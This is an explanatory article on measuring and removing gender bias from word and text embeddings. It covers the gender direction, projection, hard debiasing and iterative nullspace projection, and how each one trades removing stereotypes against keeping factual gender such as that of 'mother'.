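# Removing gender bias from embeddings while keeping useful information, and how to measure both

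## Embeddings, the gender direction and the two things to measure

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that language software uses to represent a word or a longer text. Programs learn these numbers from large collections of writing, so that texts with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. The vectors also reflect the writers' habits, including their stereotypes about men and women, so *nurse*, for instance, tends to lie nearer to *woman* than to *man*. Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce such stereotypical associations. It is difficult because gender is also part of the plain meaning of many words, such as *mother* and *gentleman*, and a procedure that removes the stereotypes can easily remove this information too.

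Much current software uses embeddings where users don't see them. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists search, clustering, recommendations, anomaly detection and classification among the common uses. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) present a Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one space. One use they name is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to a question's vector and gives them to a language model to write the answer.

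In search, the same embedding has to serve queries where gender should affect the ranking and queries where it shouldn't. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) contrasts two examples. For "ovarian cancer", documents about women should come first. For "how to become CEO", changing only a page's male wording to female wording should not affect its rank.

### Comparing two vectors

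Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. By default, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for a text and text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072. An older word2vec embedding, trained on Google News and important in this field, has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Nobody can tell what any single number encodes, because a whole vocabulary is squeezed into so few dimensions (Dev, 2020, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*), but people can compare whole vectors.

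The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, so their lengths don't affect the result. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

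Take four words with three made-up numbers each:

- *woman* = (2, 1, 2)
- *man* = (−2, 1, 2)
- *nurse* = (1, 2, 2)
- *mother* = (2, 2, 1)

Each of these vectors has length 3, since the squares of its components add up to 9. The dot product of *nurse* and *woman* is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For *nurse* and *man*, the dot product is −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is about 0.44. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) call the difference between the two distances suspicious. The closeness of *nurse* to *woman* is not in itself a sign of bias, because nurses and women are all people.

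### Static and contextual embeddings

Word2vec is a static embedding, which means each word has the same vector in every sentence. For example, *grandfather* the relative and *grandfather* the verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, share one vector. Most of the early work on gender bias used static embeddings, either word2vec or the similar GloVe.

A contextual embedding gives a vector that depends on the sentence. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how current systems compute this vector. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer produces a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding tokens. A pooling step then combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by simple averaging.

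A contextual embedding can reflect the gender stereotype of a profession even when the sentence states the person's gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?* using a Dutch version of BERT, a widely used contextual model, that they trained from scratch. They gave the model short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the profession fell on the male or female side. The vector for "plumber" often stayed on the male side despite the word *she*, and professions landed on the correct side far more often when paired with the stereotypical gender. The study covers one model in one language, with very short sentences, and a larger model might well do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that contextual embeddings are free of the problem.

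Commercial embeddings hold a lot of gender information. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports an experiment that used text-embedding-3-large to embed application files (résumés, essays, letters and transcripts). A simple linear predictor could recover applicants' self-reported gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen woman and man in the right order about 996 times in 1,000. Much of this information may be factual, since a letter that refers to an applicant as *she* states her gender outright, but the AUC doesn't show what kind of information it is.

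### The gender direction

To remove gender from an embedding, one first has to find the gender direction, the line along which male and female words differ most. The simplest way is to subtract one gendered word's vector from another's. In the toy example, *woman* minus *man* is (4, 0, 0), and dividing by the length gives the unit vector *v* = (1, 0, 0). This direction uses only the first of the three numbers, but in a real embedding it involves all 300 or 3,072 of them.

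A single pair of words gives an unreliable estimate of the gender direction. *Man* can also mean humankind, or serve as an exclamation or a verb (to man the station), and all of these senses affect its vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the ten difference vectors. One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other. With ten random vectors, the share declines gradually from one component to the next, so the direction is unlikely to be an accident of the small sample.

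A gender direction is an estimate that depends on the words used to compute it, and other methods give somewhat different directions. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, averaged the vectors of ten common female names and of ten common male names, then subtracted one average from the other. In an embedding built from Wikipedia, the cosine similarity between this direction and the one they got from word pairs was 0.809, which is close for vectors in 300 dimensions but still noticeably different from identical.

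Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*, and separately for words associated with a gender by stereotype, such as *sewing* or *football*. They then guessed each word's gender by checking whether its vector was closer to *she* or to *he*. The guess was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. They reasonably took this as a sign that the pairs capture an intuitive notion of gender. But it also means that the line from *he* to *she* distinguishes male from female words about equally well whether their gender comes from definition or stereotype.

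### Projection

With a gender direction in hand, the standard way to take gender out of a word's vector *w* is projection:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product *w · v* measures how far *w* extends along the unit vector *v*. The formula subtracts the part of *w* along *v* and leaves the part at right angles to *v* unchanged. The new vector has no component along *v*, because *w′ · v* = *w · v* − (*w · v*)(*v · v*), which is 0 since *v · v* = 1.

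For *nurse* in the toy example, *w · v* is 1, so the new vector is (1, 2, 2) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 2). Its cosine similarity to both *woman* and *man* is now 0.71, so the stereotype is gone.

Applying the same formula to every word turns both *woman* and *man* into (0, 1, 2), so the embedding no longer distinguishes them. Something close to this happens in real embeddings too. Dev and Phillips expected *he* and *she* to land in almost the same place after projection, with *man* and *woman* a little further apart because *man* has extra senses. They also expected little harm overall, since the procedure removes only one dimension in 300, but the harm depends on what information that dimension held.

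### Why one score is not enough

A system should infer that a person is a woman from the word *mother*, but not from *nurse*. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) uses the term factual gender for words like *mother*, where gender is part of the meaning, and stereotypical gender for links like the one between *nurse* and women, which can differ between times and cultures. Other papers call factual gender definitional or lexical.

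Suppose we measure bias in the toy embedding by subtracting the similarity of *nurse* to *man* from its similarity to *woman*. A difference of zero means no stereotype. The corresponding difference for *mother* measures how much factual gender information the embedding holds, so it should be large.

| Embedding | Gap for *nurse* | Gap for *mother* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Projection on all four words | 0 | 0 |
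| Projection on *nurse* only | 0 | 0.89 |

The middle row shows an embedding that has lost all gender information, and the last row shows a repaired one. They have the same value in the *nurse* column, which is the only column a bias score covers. Common measures are more elaborate. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), for example, compares how close two sets of words are to two sets of attributes. But if the tested words are all occupations and the like, the score leaves out *mother*, however refined the measure is. The *mother* column isn't enough by itself either, because the original embedding gets a perfect score there before any debiasing.

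This also happens with real language models. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tested models on sentences with a gendered word blanked out, some of which made the gender clear and some of which gave no clue to it. It compared BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with their distilled versions, which are smaller copies trained to imitate the originals. On the sentences without clues, distilled BERT scored around 20% better on fairness than the original, and distilled RoBERTa around 30% better. On the sentences with clues, the distilled models' scores were more than 25% lower. In a further test on the sentences with clues, BERT's first choice for the blank was a gendered word, right or wrong, about 80% of the time, compared with 58% for distilled BERT. The smaller model probably looked fairer only because it gave low probabilities to all gendered words, which also shrank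 the difference between male and female ones.

### How the question developed

The earliest proposal, Schmidt's 2015 blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, suggested removing gender from word embeddings entirely. A year later, Bolukbasi and colleagues set the aim that most later work has kept, which is to make neutral words such as *nurse* equally distant from *he* and *she* while preserving definitional links such as the one between *man* and *father*. They checked only fairly loosely that useful information was preserved. Crowd workers found about as many gender-appropriate analogies in the embedding after debiasing as before, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed, with one word-similarity score going from 62.3 to 62.4.

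However, general benchmarks contain few questions about gender, so a steady score on them is weak evidence that gender information has survived. Dev, Li and colleagues made this point in *OSCaR* (2020) and built dedicated tests of retention, meaning how much of the gender information meant to be kept remains after debiasing. Later work, including that of Zakizadeh and colleagues (2023), proposed single scores that combine fairness with gender knowledge.

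More recent work studies the same question in language models that generate text. A 2025 paper by Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil includes both aims in its title, "Remove stereotypes and keep factual gender". In 2026 Veloso and Schütze switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b. This weakened both the stereotyped predictions and the factually correct ones, so someone using a benchmark of stereotypes alone could have mistaken the damage for success.

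## Deciding which gender associations to keep

Before debiasing an embedding, someone has to decide which links between words and gender to keep, and the vectors alone don't contain enough information to decide this. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used the same formula to measure several associations in one GloVe embedding. Names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than names of insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 (the maximum is 2). European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American ones were, with an effect size of 1.41. The effect sizes are nearly equal, but only the second association is a prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that people can identify a prejudice only by the harm it does, so removing it takes knowledge of a society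 as well as an algorithm.

### Four kinds of association

*Matriarch* is an easy case because it means a female head of a family. Its link to women is factual gender, and an embedding without that link has lost part of the word's meaning. Dev and colleagues compiled a long list of such words for their tests, including relatives (*niece*, *stepmother*), titles (*duchess*, *empress*) and female forms of job names (*actress*, *policewoman*). They put *nurse*, *receptionist* and *homemaker* on a separate list of stereotypically female occupations. Unlike *nurse*, *policewoman* refers only to women by definition, regardless of how many women do either job.

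*Beard* and *uterus* are harder to classify. Bolukbasi and colleagues call them arguably gender-specific, but neither word has a counterpart for the other gender, so they don't fit into a list of pairs like *mother* and *father*.

Names form another group. Most people called Mary are women because of how parents choose names, but there are exceptions. Veloso and Schütze follow the field's custom of counting names as factual gender, but admit that a guess based on a name can be wrong. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could recover from an embedding the proportion of men and women with a given name, which suggests that the gender of a name is a matter of degree. There is also some evidence that names carry more stereotype than other gendered words. Of the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues tried, *Mary* and *John* had the lowest accuracy in identifying the gender of definitional words,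 at 75%, but their accuracy on stereotypical words was 87%.

Spanish nouns have grammatical gender, which English almost entirely lacks. For example, *mesa* (table) is feminine and *libro* (book) is masculine. Articles and adjectives must agree with the noun, so feminine nouns tend to appear next to feminine forms. Because embeddings are learned from which words appear together, the vector for *mesa* can end up closer to words for women for purely grammatical reasons. A noun's gender also need not match the gender of the person it refers to, as *la víctima* (the victim) is feminine even when the victim is a man. For many occupations, however, the two do match, as in *enfermera* (female nurse) and *enfermero* (male nurse). Removing everything feminine or masculine from a Spanish embedding would lose this factual gender, along with information needed to generate grammatical sentences.

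French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, repeat an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who gave Google Translate a sentence about a couple with "his car and her car". The French version had *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which is grammatical but loses the information about each owner's gender.

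Nearly all of the disagreement about what to keep concerns the remaining words, which have no gender in their meaning, such as *nurse*, *programmer* and *submissive*. Much of it is about whether the association is accurate. The link between *nurse* and women is at least partly a statistical association, since it reflects the real proportion of nurses who are women. Other links exaggerate a real difference or have no basis at all. For many words, nobody can tell whether the link is accurate. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, give the example of *honorable*, which lies close to *man*, and *submissive*, which lies closer to *woman*. No census records traits like these, so the best data they could find for comparison were surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated 230 adjectives by their association with men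 or women, and those ratings are opinions too.

### Checking occupations against labour statistics

Occupations are easier to check, because governments count who works in them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) measured how much more closely a GloVe embedding associated each of 50 occupation words with female words than with male words. The paper compared these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The paper calls associations like these veridical, meaning true to how things currently are.

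Garg and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as *she* and *female*, and did the same for men. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between its distances to the two averages and compared this difference with the relative percentage of women in that occupation in 2015. The percentages explained about half of the variation in this difference (r² = 0.499), and about 60% for professional occupations, such as *nurse*, *engineer* and *judge*. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women showed little bias either way.

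They then repeated the test on nine older embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The correlation with census figures was significant in every decade but weaker, with an r² as low as 0.123. Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were consistently closer to the words for men, so part of the association with men in these embeddings did not reflect any difference in the workforce.

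Researchers have found the same pattern outside the United States. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with official statistics for the United Kingdom. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) made the same comparison for Japanese texts and occupations from 1900 to 1998.

| Study | Country | Correlation | Variation explained |
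|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | United States | 0.90 | 81% |
| Garg and colleagues (Google News) | United States | 0.71 | 50% |
| *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | United Kingdom | 0.57 | 32% |
| *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* | Japan | 0.36 | 13% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The figure of 0.90 is at the top of a wide range. The studies used different texts, occupations and formulas, so the table isn't a ranking of the countries.

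Even a high correlation doesn't prove that the embedding holds facts about the workforce, because occupations with many women usually have a female stereotype too. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in a preprint with the same title, tried to separate the two using ratings of occupational stereotypes that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. In separate regressions, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding and the share of women explained 41%. When both were in one regression, the ratings still had a clear effect, but the share of women added nothing significant. This suggests that the embedding follows what people think of an occupation more closely than who works in it, though the two overlap too much to rule out any influence from the real shares.

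An association can also have the right direction but the wrong strength. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audited the fictional workers that language models generated for 41 occupations. Compared with US labour statistics, the models produced too few women in occupations dominated by men and too many in occupations dominated by women. At the median occupation, where about 36% of real workers were women, the share of women among the generated workers was 6.1 percentage points too low.

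An association may be accurate for one country, year or occupational category and inaccurate for another, so someone has to choose which statistic to compare it with. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) matches 15 occupations to categories in the 2025 US figures, and it matches *scientist* to "Life, physical, and social science occupations". That category is a reasonable choice, but it may not represent physicists or psychologists well.

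### How a correct share gives wrong answers

People call gender associations "accurate" in three senses. A matriarch is a woman by definition. Most elementary school teachers in the United States are women, which is a fact about a population. The teacher in a particular sentence may be a woman, but that is a fact about one person, and the population share can't establish it.

Suppose that 90% of the people in some occupation are women and that an embedding reflects this perfectly. A program has to choose *he* or *she* for each of 1,000 workers in that occupation, based only on their occupation. If it always chooses *she*, it will be right for all 900 women and wrong for all 100 men.

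If the program instead chose *she* at random 90% of the time, its output would match the true share of women, but it would make more errors. It would choose the wrong pronoun for 90 of the 900 women and 90 of the 100 men, for a total of 180 errors, compared with 100 if it always chose *she*.

Many real occupations are less lopsided, so guessing a pronoun from the occupation causes more errors. Women make up 78.6% of US elementary and middle school teachers, according to labour statistics reported by Fortune (2024), so always choosing *she* would be wrong for about 214 in 1,000.

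A strong association can override information about the individual, so that information is not always a sufficient remedy. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has one pronoun for *he* and *she*. When they translated the Turkish back into English, the second sentence became "She is a nurse," even though the first still contained the word *brother*. *She* is wrong for John's brother, even if it could be defended as a guess about nurses in general.

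### The dispute over true statistics

Deery and Bailey argue that debiasing should often leave in a gender association that matches real-world proportions. They distinguish descriptive accuracy, or reflecting the world or people's language as it is, from normative correctness, or reflecting it as it ought to be. They imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. If somebody robs a shop, the iBlur hides the robber's face, and the police can't use the picture. In their view, a debiased language system can fail in the same way, by hiding evidence that people need to correct an injustice.

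One of their examples comes from Harini Suresh and John Guttag. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, and Google had changed its image search for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. Someone using the results to measure the disparity could conclude that it was smaller than it is. Deery and Bailey add that real search results were probably never an accurate sample, so they offer this as an idealised case.

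Historical research is a more convincing example. The studies of American and Japanese texts above depend on the associations that debiasing removes. A historian who used a debiased embedding to study attitudes in the 1950s would find less sexism than the texts contain, and could easily mistake the effect of debiasing for a fact about the period.

There is also a practical reason to keep the information in an embedding or model. Developers often release one for general use, and others build it into applications that the developers never hear about. None of those applications can recover information that was removed before release. Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to leave the model alone and correct its output, much as an orchestra can have musicians audition behind a screen without first changing the jury's prejudices.

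The other side points out that a statistic can be true because of an injustice. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu, who describes a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator of who is on staff. A visitor who assumes that a particular Black guest is staff still wrongs the guest, even though the statistics support the assumption. Suresh and Guttag call the corresponding problem in software "historical bias", which can arise even when the data are a perfect sample of the world.

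The argument becomes stronger when the system's decisions affect the statistic. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. Suppose two pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the embedding places *computer programmer* closer to male names, John's page comes first. Even a tiny advantage is enough to put one page above another, and if every male name had it, all the men would come before all the women. Employers who start at the top would then see fewer women and perhaps hire fewer. The share of women in the field would fall, and the association between programming and men would look more accurate.

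Deery and Bailey accept that this risk is real. They describe how a model's output can reach many more people than wrote the biased texts. Some readers repeat what they read, and their writing becomes training data for later models.

Both sides are right about some uses. Removing a true association damages the result if the aim is to describe texts or a society. For decisions about a person, the share of women in an occupation shows who holds the job now but is little help in predicting whether a particular applicant would do it well. The claim that debiasing deprives a system of facts is also weaker for an application that can consult other sources. A program that needs to know how many nurses are women can look up the figure. That is much more reliable than inferring it from vectors that track the real shares as loosely as those in the table.

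Some in-between cases depend on what the output looks like. A speech recognition program should transcribe a sexist sentence word for word, but a chatbot shouldn't give the same sentence as its own answer. In translation, correcting the output can work well. Since 2018, Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish *O bir doktor*, which leaves the choice to the user. Rankings are harder to correct afterwards because the effect of gender is spread over thousands of scores instead of appearing in a single word, which is a good reason to remove the association from an embedding that ranks job applicants.

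Keeping factual gender and removing stereotypes is a sensible default for a general-purpose embedding, but it isn't right for every application. A system that ranks applicants, for example, should ignore even factual gender, such as when a reference letter correctly calls the applicant *she*. One practical answer is to keep the original embedding for research and make debiased copies for particular tasks.

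Researchers also disagree about whether the associations are accurate. Deery and Bailey discuss the objection by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that large collections of web text underrepresent marginalised people. An embedding can accurately describe the language of frequent web users without accurately describing how everyone else speaks. In that case, there is less accuracy to protect, which weakens the argument for leaving the model alone.

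### Word lists and ratings

The decision about what to keep usually has to be written as a list of words that software can use. Bolukbasi and colleagues divide the vocabulary into gender-specific words, which keep their gender, and gender-neutral words, which lose it. They note that listing the gender-specific words is often easier because there are far fewer of them. Every word missing from that list then counts as neutral, so if the list omits *matriarch*, the procedure removes its gender just as it does for *nurse*. Some later methods use finer divisions, such as Kaneko and Bollegala's, which has separate lists for female, male, neutral and stereotyped words.

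Lists also contain questionable entries. The definitionally female words that Dev and colleagues used include *witch*, although people sometimes call men witches, and *mummy*, which can also mean a preserved body. *Lady* appears twice. These entries matter little in a long list, but they show that "factual gender" in an experiment means whatever the list contains. Words with two meanings are a bigger problem when an embedding has one vector per word, because keeping the gender of *mummy* the parent also keeps it for *mummy* the body.

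For occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no list with human ratings. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged whether each occupation word was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, giving each word a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked about stereotypes instead of the workers' own biases because people agree more about stereotypes and may be more comfortable discussing them. The ratings had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the words' positions along the line from *he* to *she* in the embedding.

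Someone still has to turn such ratings into a decision. The workers judged 150 word pairs that the embedding had produced as analogies to *she*/*he*, and the researchers counted a pair as stereotyped if at least five of the ten workers said it was. Twenty-nine pairs met this standard, including *nurse*/*surgeon* and *cupcakes*/*pizzas*. A different cut-off or group of workers could have produced a different list.

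The ratings also don't show whether a stereotype matches the facts. An occupation with 90% women and one with 50% women could get the same score if people think of both as women's work. Someone who wants to keep true shares and remove only exaggerations therefore needs labour statistics as well. The 2017 preprint by Garg and colleagues suggests how to combine the two. They used the share of women in each occupation to predict its position in the embedding, then measured how far the actual position was from the prediction. They did the same for the crowd ratings. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.65, so where the embedding went beyond the statistics, people's stereotypes tended to do so too. This excess would be a reasonable target for removal. But the method works only for occupations with good data, and it leaves in the true shares that cause trouble when a system judges individuals.

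### What binary lists leave out

Nearly all of these lists have two columns, one for women and one for men. Garg and colleagues acknowledge nonbinary categories and say they used only two for technical reasons. Part of the difficulty is the data, because a comparison with labour statistics needs counts by gender, and the US figures in these studies give the share of women.

Measuring gender along a line from *he* to *she* can also fail to distinguish words that have no gender from words for nonbinary people. Debiasing puts *nurse* in the middle of this line to make it gender-neutral, but a word for a nonbinary person could end up in the same place, even though its meaning includes gender. The pronoun *they* is particularly difficult because it can refer to several people, to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know, or to one nonbinary person.

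Neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as *xe*, pose a further problem because they appear rarely in the training text. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 language models, including older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2, on tasks about stereotypes and occupations. None produced a neopronoun unless the prompt already contained one. Newer models may do better, but a word list built only from pairs like *he* and *she* wouldn't detect the improvement, or the damage if debiasing removed an embedding's information about neopronouns.

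## Why removing a gender direction also removes useful information

Projection removes a word's position on the gender direction, whether that position comes mostly from the word's definition, as with *mother*, or mostly from a stereotype, as with *nurse*.

### Mother, father and nurse

Suppose each word has two made-up numbers. The first is its position on the gender direction, with female words negative, and the second stands for the rest of its meaning:

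- *mother* = (−0.6, 0.8)
- *father* = (0.6, 0.8)
- *nurse* = (−0.28, 0.96)

All three vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarities are their dot products. The similarity of *nurse* to *mother* is 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936, and to *father* it is −0.168 + 0.768 = 0.600; the gap of 0.336 is the stereotype. *Mother* and *father* have a similarity of only −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 because they differ so much in gender.

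Projection sets the first number to 0 in every vector. *Nurse* becomes (0, 0.96), which is equally similar to *mother* and *father*, so the stereotype is gone. But *mother* and *father* both become (0, 0.8). Their similarity rises from 0.28 to 1, and a program that receives only these vectors can't distinguish the two words.

| Treatment | *nurse*–*mother* | *nurse*–*father* | *mother*–*father* |
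|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.280 |
| Halve the gender component of every word | 0.977 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Remove it from every word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove it from *nurse* only | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.280 |

The row of ones is partly an artefact of using two dimensions, since removing one leaves nothing to distinguish a nurse from a parent. A real embedding would have 299 other dimensions to distinguish them. Those dimensions would separate *mother* from *father* much less, because the two words differ in little except gender.

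The second row shows that removing only part of the gender components doesn't avoid the problem. Halving them leaves about a third of the stereotype but already makes *mother* and *father* much more alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried a gentler method of roughly this kind, which applies one transformation to all words and has adjustable strength. It removed fewer stereotypes than their main method did.

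In real embeddings, the size of a word's gender component is not a reliable sign of factual gender, although in the example *mother* does have a larger component than *nurse*. In the Google News embedding, even *male* lies on the female side of the gender direction, though not as far along as *female*. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that this comes from phrases such as "male nurse", since writers tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected.

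Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, worked out what projection does to the distance between any two words. It follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

$$d_{\text{after}}^2 = d_{\text{before}}^2 - (g_1 - g_2)^2$$

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two words' gender components. If they are equal, the distance doesn't change. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as reassurance that projection does little damage to the space, which is true for most pairs of words. But distances change most between words with very different gender components, including the pairs whose difference is factual. In the example, the distance between *mother* and *father* falls from 1.2 to 0.

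### Linear projection and the matriarch example

Plain linear projection applies the formula to every word in the vocabulary. It removes each word vector's entire component along the gender direction and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

Dev and colleagues showed the effect on a model they trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one example, the first sentence was "A matriarch sold a watch" and the second was "A woman sold a watch". With the original GloVe embedding, the model correctly gave entailment a probability of 97%. After projection, it gave entailment 16% and neutral 62%. The remaining 22% must have gone to contradiction, which was therefore rated more likely than entailment.

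The average damage was smaller than in this example. On about 47,000 sentence pairs where a gendered word made entailment the correct answer, the model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 86.5%. On a similar number of pairs where the genders conflicted, such as a lady in one sentence and a man in the other, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 71.3%. The model's score on the ordinary test for this task fell only from 87.3 to 87.1.

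### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing method limits this loss by dividing the vocabulary into gender-specific and gender-neutral words.

Words that should be neutral, such as *nurse*, go through a step called neutralise. It projects out the gender component and rescales the vector to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|}$$

In this formula, *w_B* is the part of the vector along the gender direction. *Nurse* becomes (0, 1), and its similarity to both *mother* and *father* is 0.8, as in the last row of the table above.

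Pairs such as *mother* and *father* go through a second step, equalise. It makes the two words identical in everything except gender, and places them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point:

$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_B - \mu_B}{\|w_B - \mu_B\|}$$

Here *μ* is the average of the two vectors, *μ_B* is its gender component, and *ν* is the average minus that component. In the example, *mother* and *father* are already symmetrical, so the step leaves them unchanged.

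Suppose *female* is at (−0.6, 0.8) and *male* is at (−0.28, 0.96). Both have a negative first coordinate, which puts them on the female side, as in the Google News embedding. Their average is (−0.44, 0.88), so *ν* is (0, 0.88) and the square root, √(1 − 0.88²), is about 0.475. The equalize step moves *female* to (−0.475, 0.88) and *male* to (0.475, 0.88), so any neutral word is now equally close to both.

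Equalising can remove stereotypes that lie outside the gender direction. For example, *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and the gap is larger than the usual one between female and male words. Projection alone wouldn't remove the excess. But averaging the two words' vectors also affects differences unrelated to stereotypes. For instance, Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that it erases a difference in usage, since only *grandfather* is also a verb.

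Hard debiasing leaves the vectors of the remaining gender-specific words unchanged, so whether it preserves factual gender depends largely on whether the list of those words is complete.

### Why an exemption list can't cover a vocabulary

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their list of gender-specific words by searching the dictionary definitions of 26,377 common words and phrases for terms such as *female*, *husband* and *boy*. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 218 words. When in doubt, they classified a word as neutral.

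The list of words exempt from debiasing contains *matriarch* but not *patriarch*, although both were in the vocabulary, so debiasing removes gender only from *patriarch*. The list also contains *deer* and *lion*, presumably because their definitions mention males. After debiasing, the researchers searched for pairs of words that differ in the way *she* differs from *he*, and the results included *elephant* and *lion*. *Lion* had kept its male component, while *elephant* had lost any gender component it had.

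The full embedding is too large to sort by hand, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on the 218 words and used it to label the rest, which gave a list of 6,449 gender-specific words. The classifier was right about more than 99% of words in testing, but gender-specific words are so rare that a program that called every word neutral would also have been right 99% of the time. The F-score is more informative. It combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words that the classifier finds. The classifier's F-score was 0.627 out of 1, so the longer list probably misses many gender-specific words and includes many neutral ones.

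Names are particularly difficult because there are thousands of them, new ones keep appearing, and they don't come in pairs like *uncle* and *aunt*, so the equalise step can't help. Dev and colleagues measured how strongly an embedding still linked 700 mostly male and 700 mostly female names to words such as *brother* and *sister*. Before debiasing, the score was 1.874. Hard debiasing, whose word lists didn't protect the names, lowered it to 0.822, while plain projection lowered it only to 1.389. For *he* and *she*, which the lists did protect, the score was 1.667 after hard debiasing and 0.385 after projection.

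Words with two meanings, such as *mummy*, are another difficulty. *Nursing* is gender-neutral as a profession, but Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that only women nurse in the sense of breastfeeding.

A list of exempt words is even less useful for embeddings of whole texts. The sentence "My mother is a nurse" has a single vector, which combines the factual gender of *mother* with the stereotype attached to *nurse*. A list can't exempt *mother* from projection because the word no longer has its own vector.

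### Iterative nullspace projection

The methods so far remove one direction, but a program can often still work out a word's gender from the others. Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove these too. It aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict gender from the embeddings better than a constant guess. The procedure is a loop:

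1. Label a set of words as male, female or neutral.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
3. Project all the vectors so that the directions the classifier used are gone.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

"Nullspace" refers to the third step, which projects every word vector into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier outputs zero.

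In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a GloVe embedding limited to its 150,000 most common words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. Learning the directions from data worked better than taking them from word pairs such as *woman* and *man*. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%.

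The method removes factual gender because of how the training words were labelled. The researchers took the 7,500 words furthest towards *he* on the line between *he* and *she*, and the 7,500 furthest towards *she*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that position on this line identifies stereotypical words almost as well as definitional ones. The classifier was therefore not trained to separate the two kinds, and each round removed information that helped to predict either. The paper's version has no step to protect words such as *mother*, though Dev and colleagues used such a step, with a list of exempt words.

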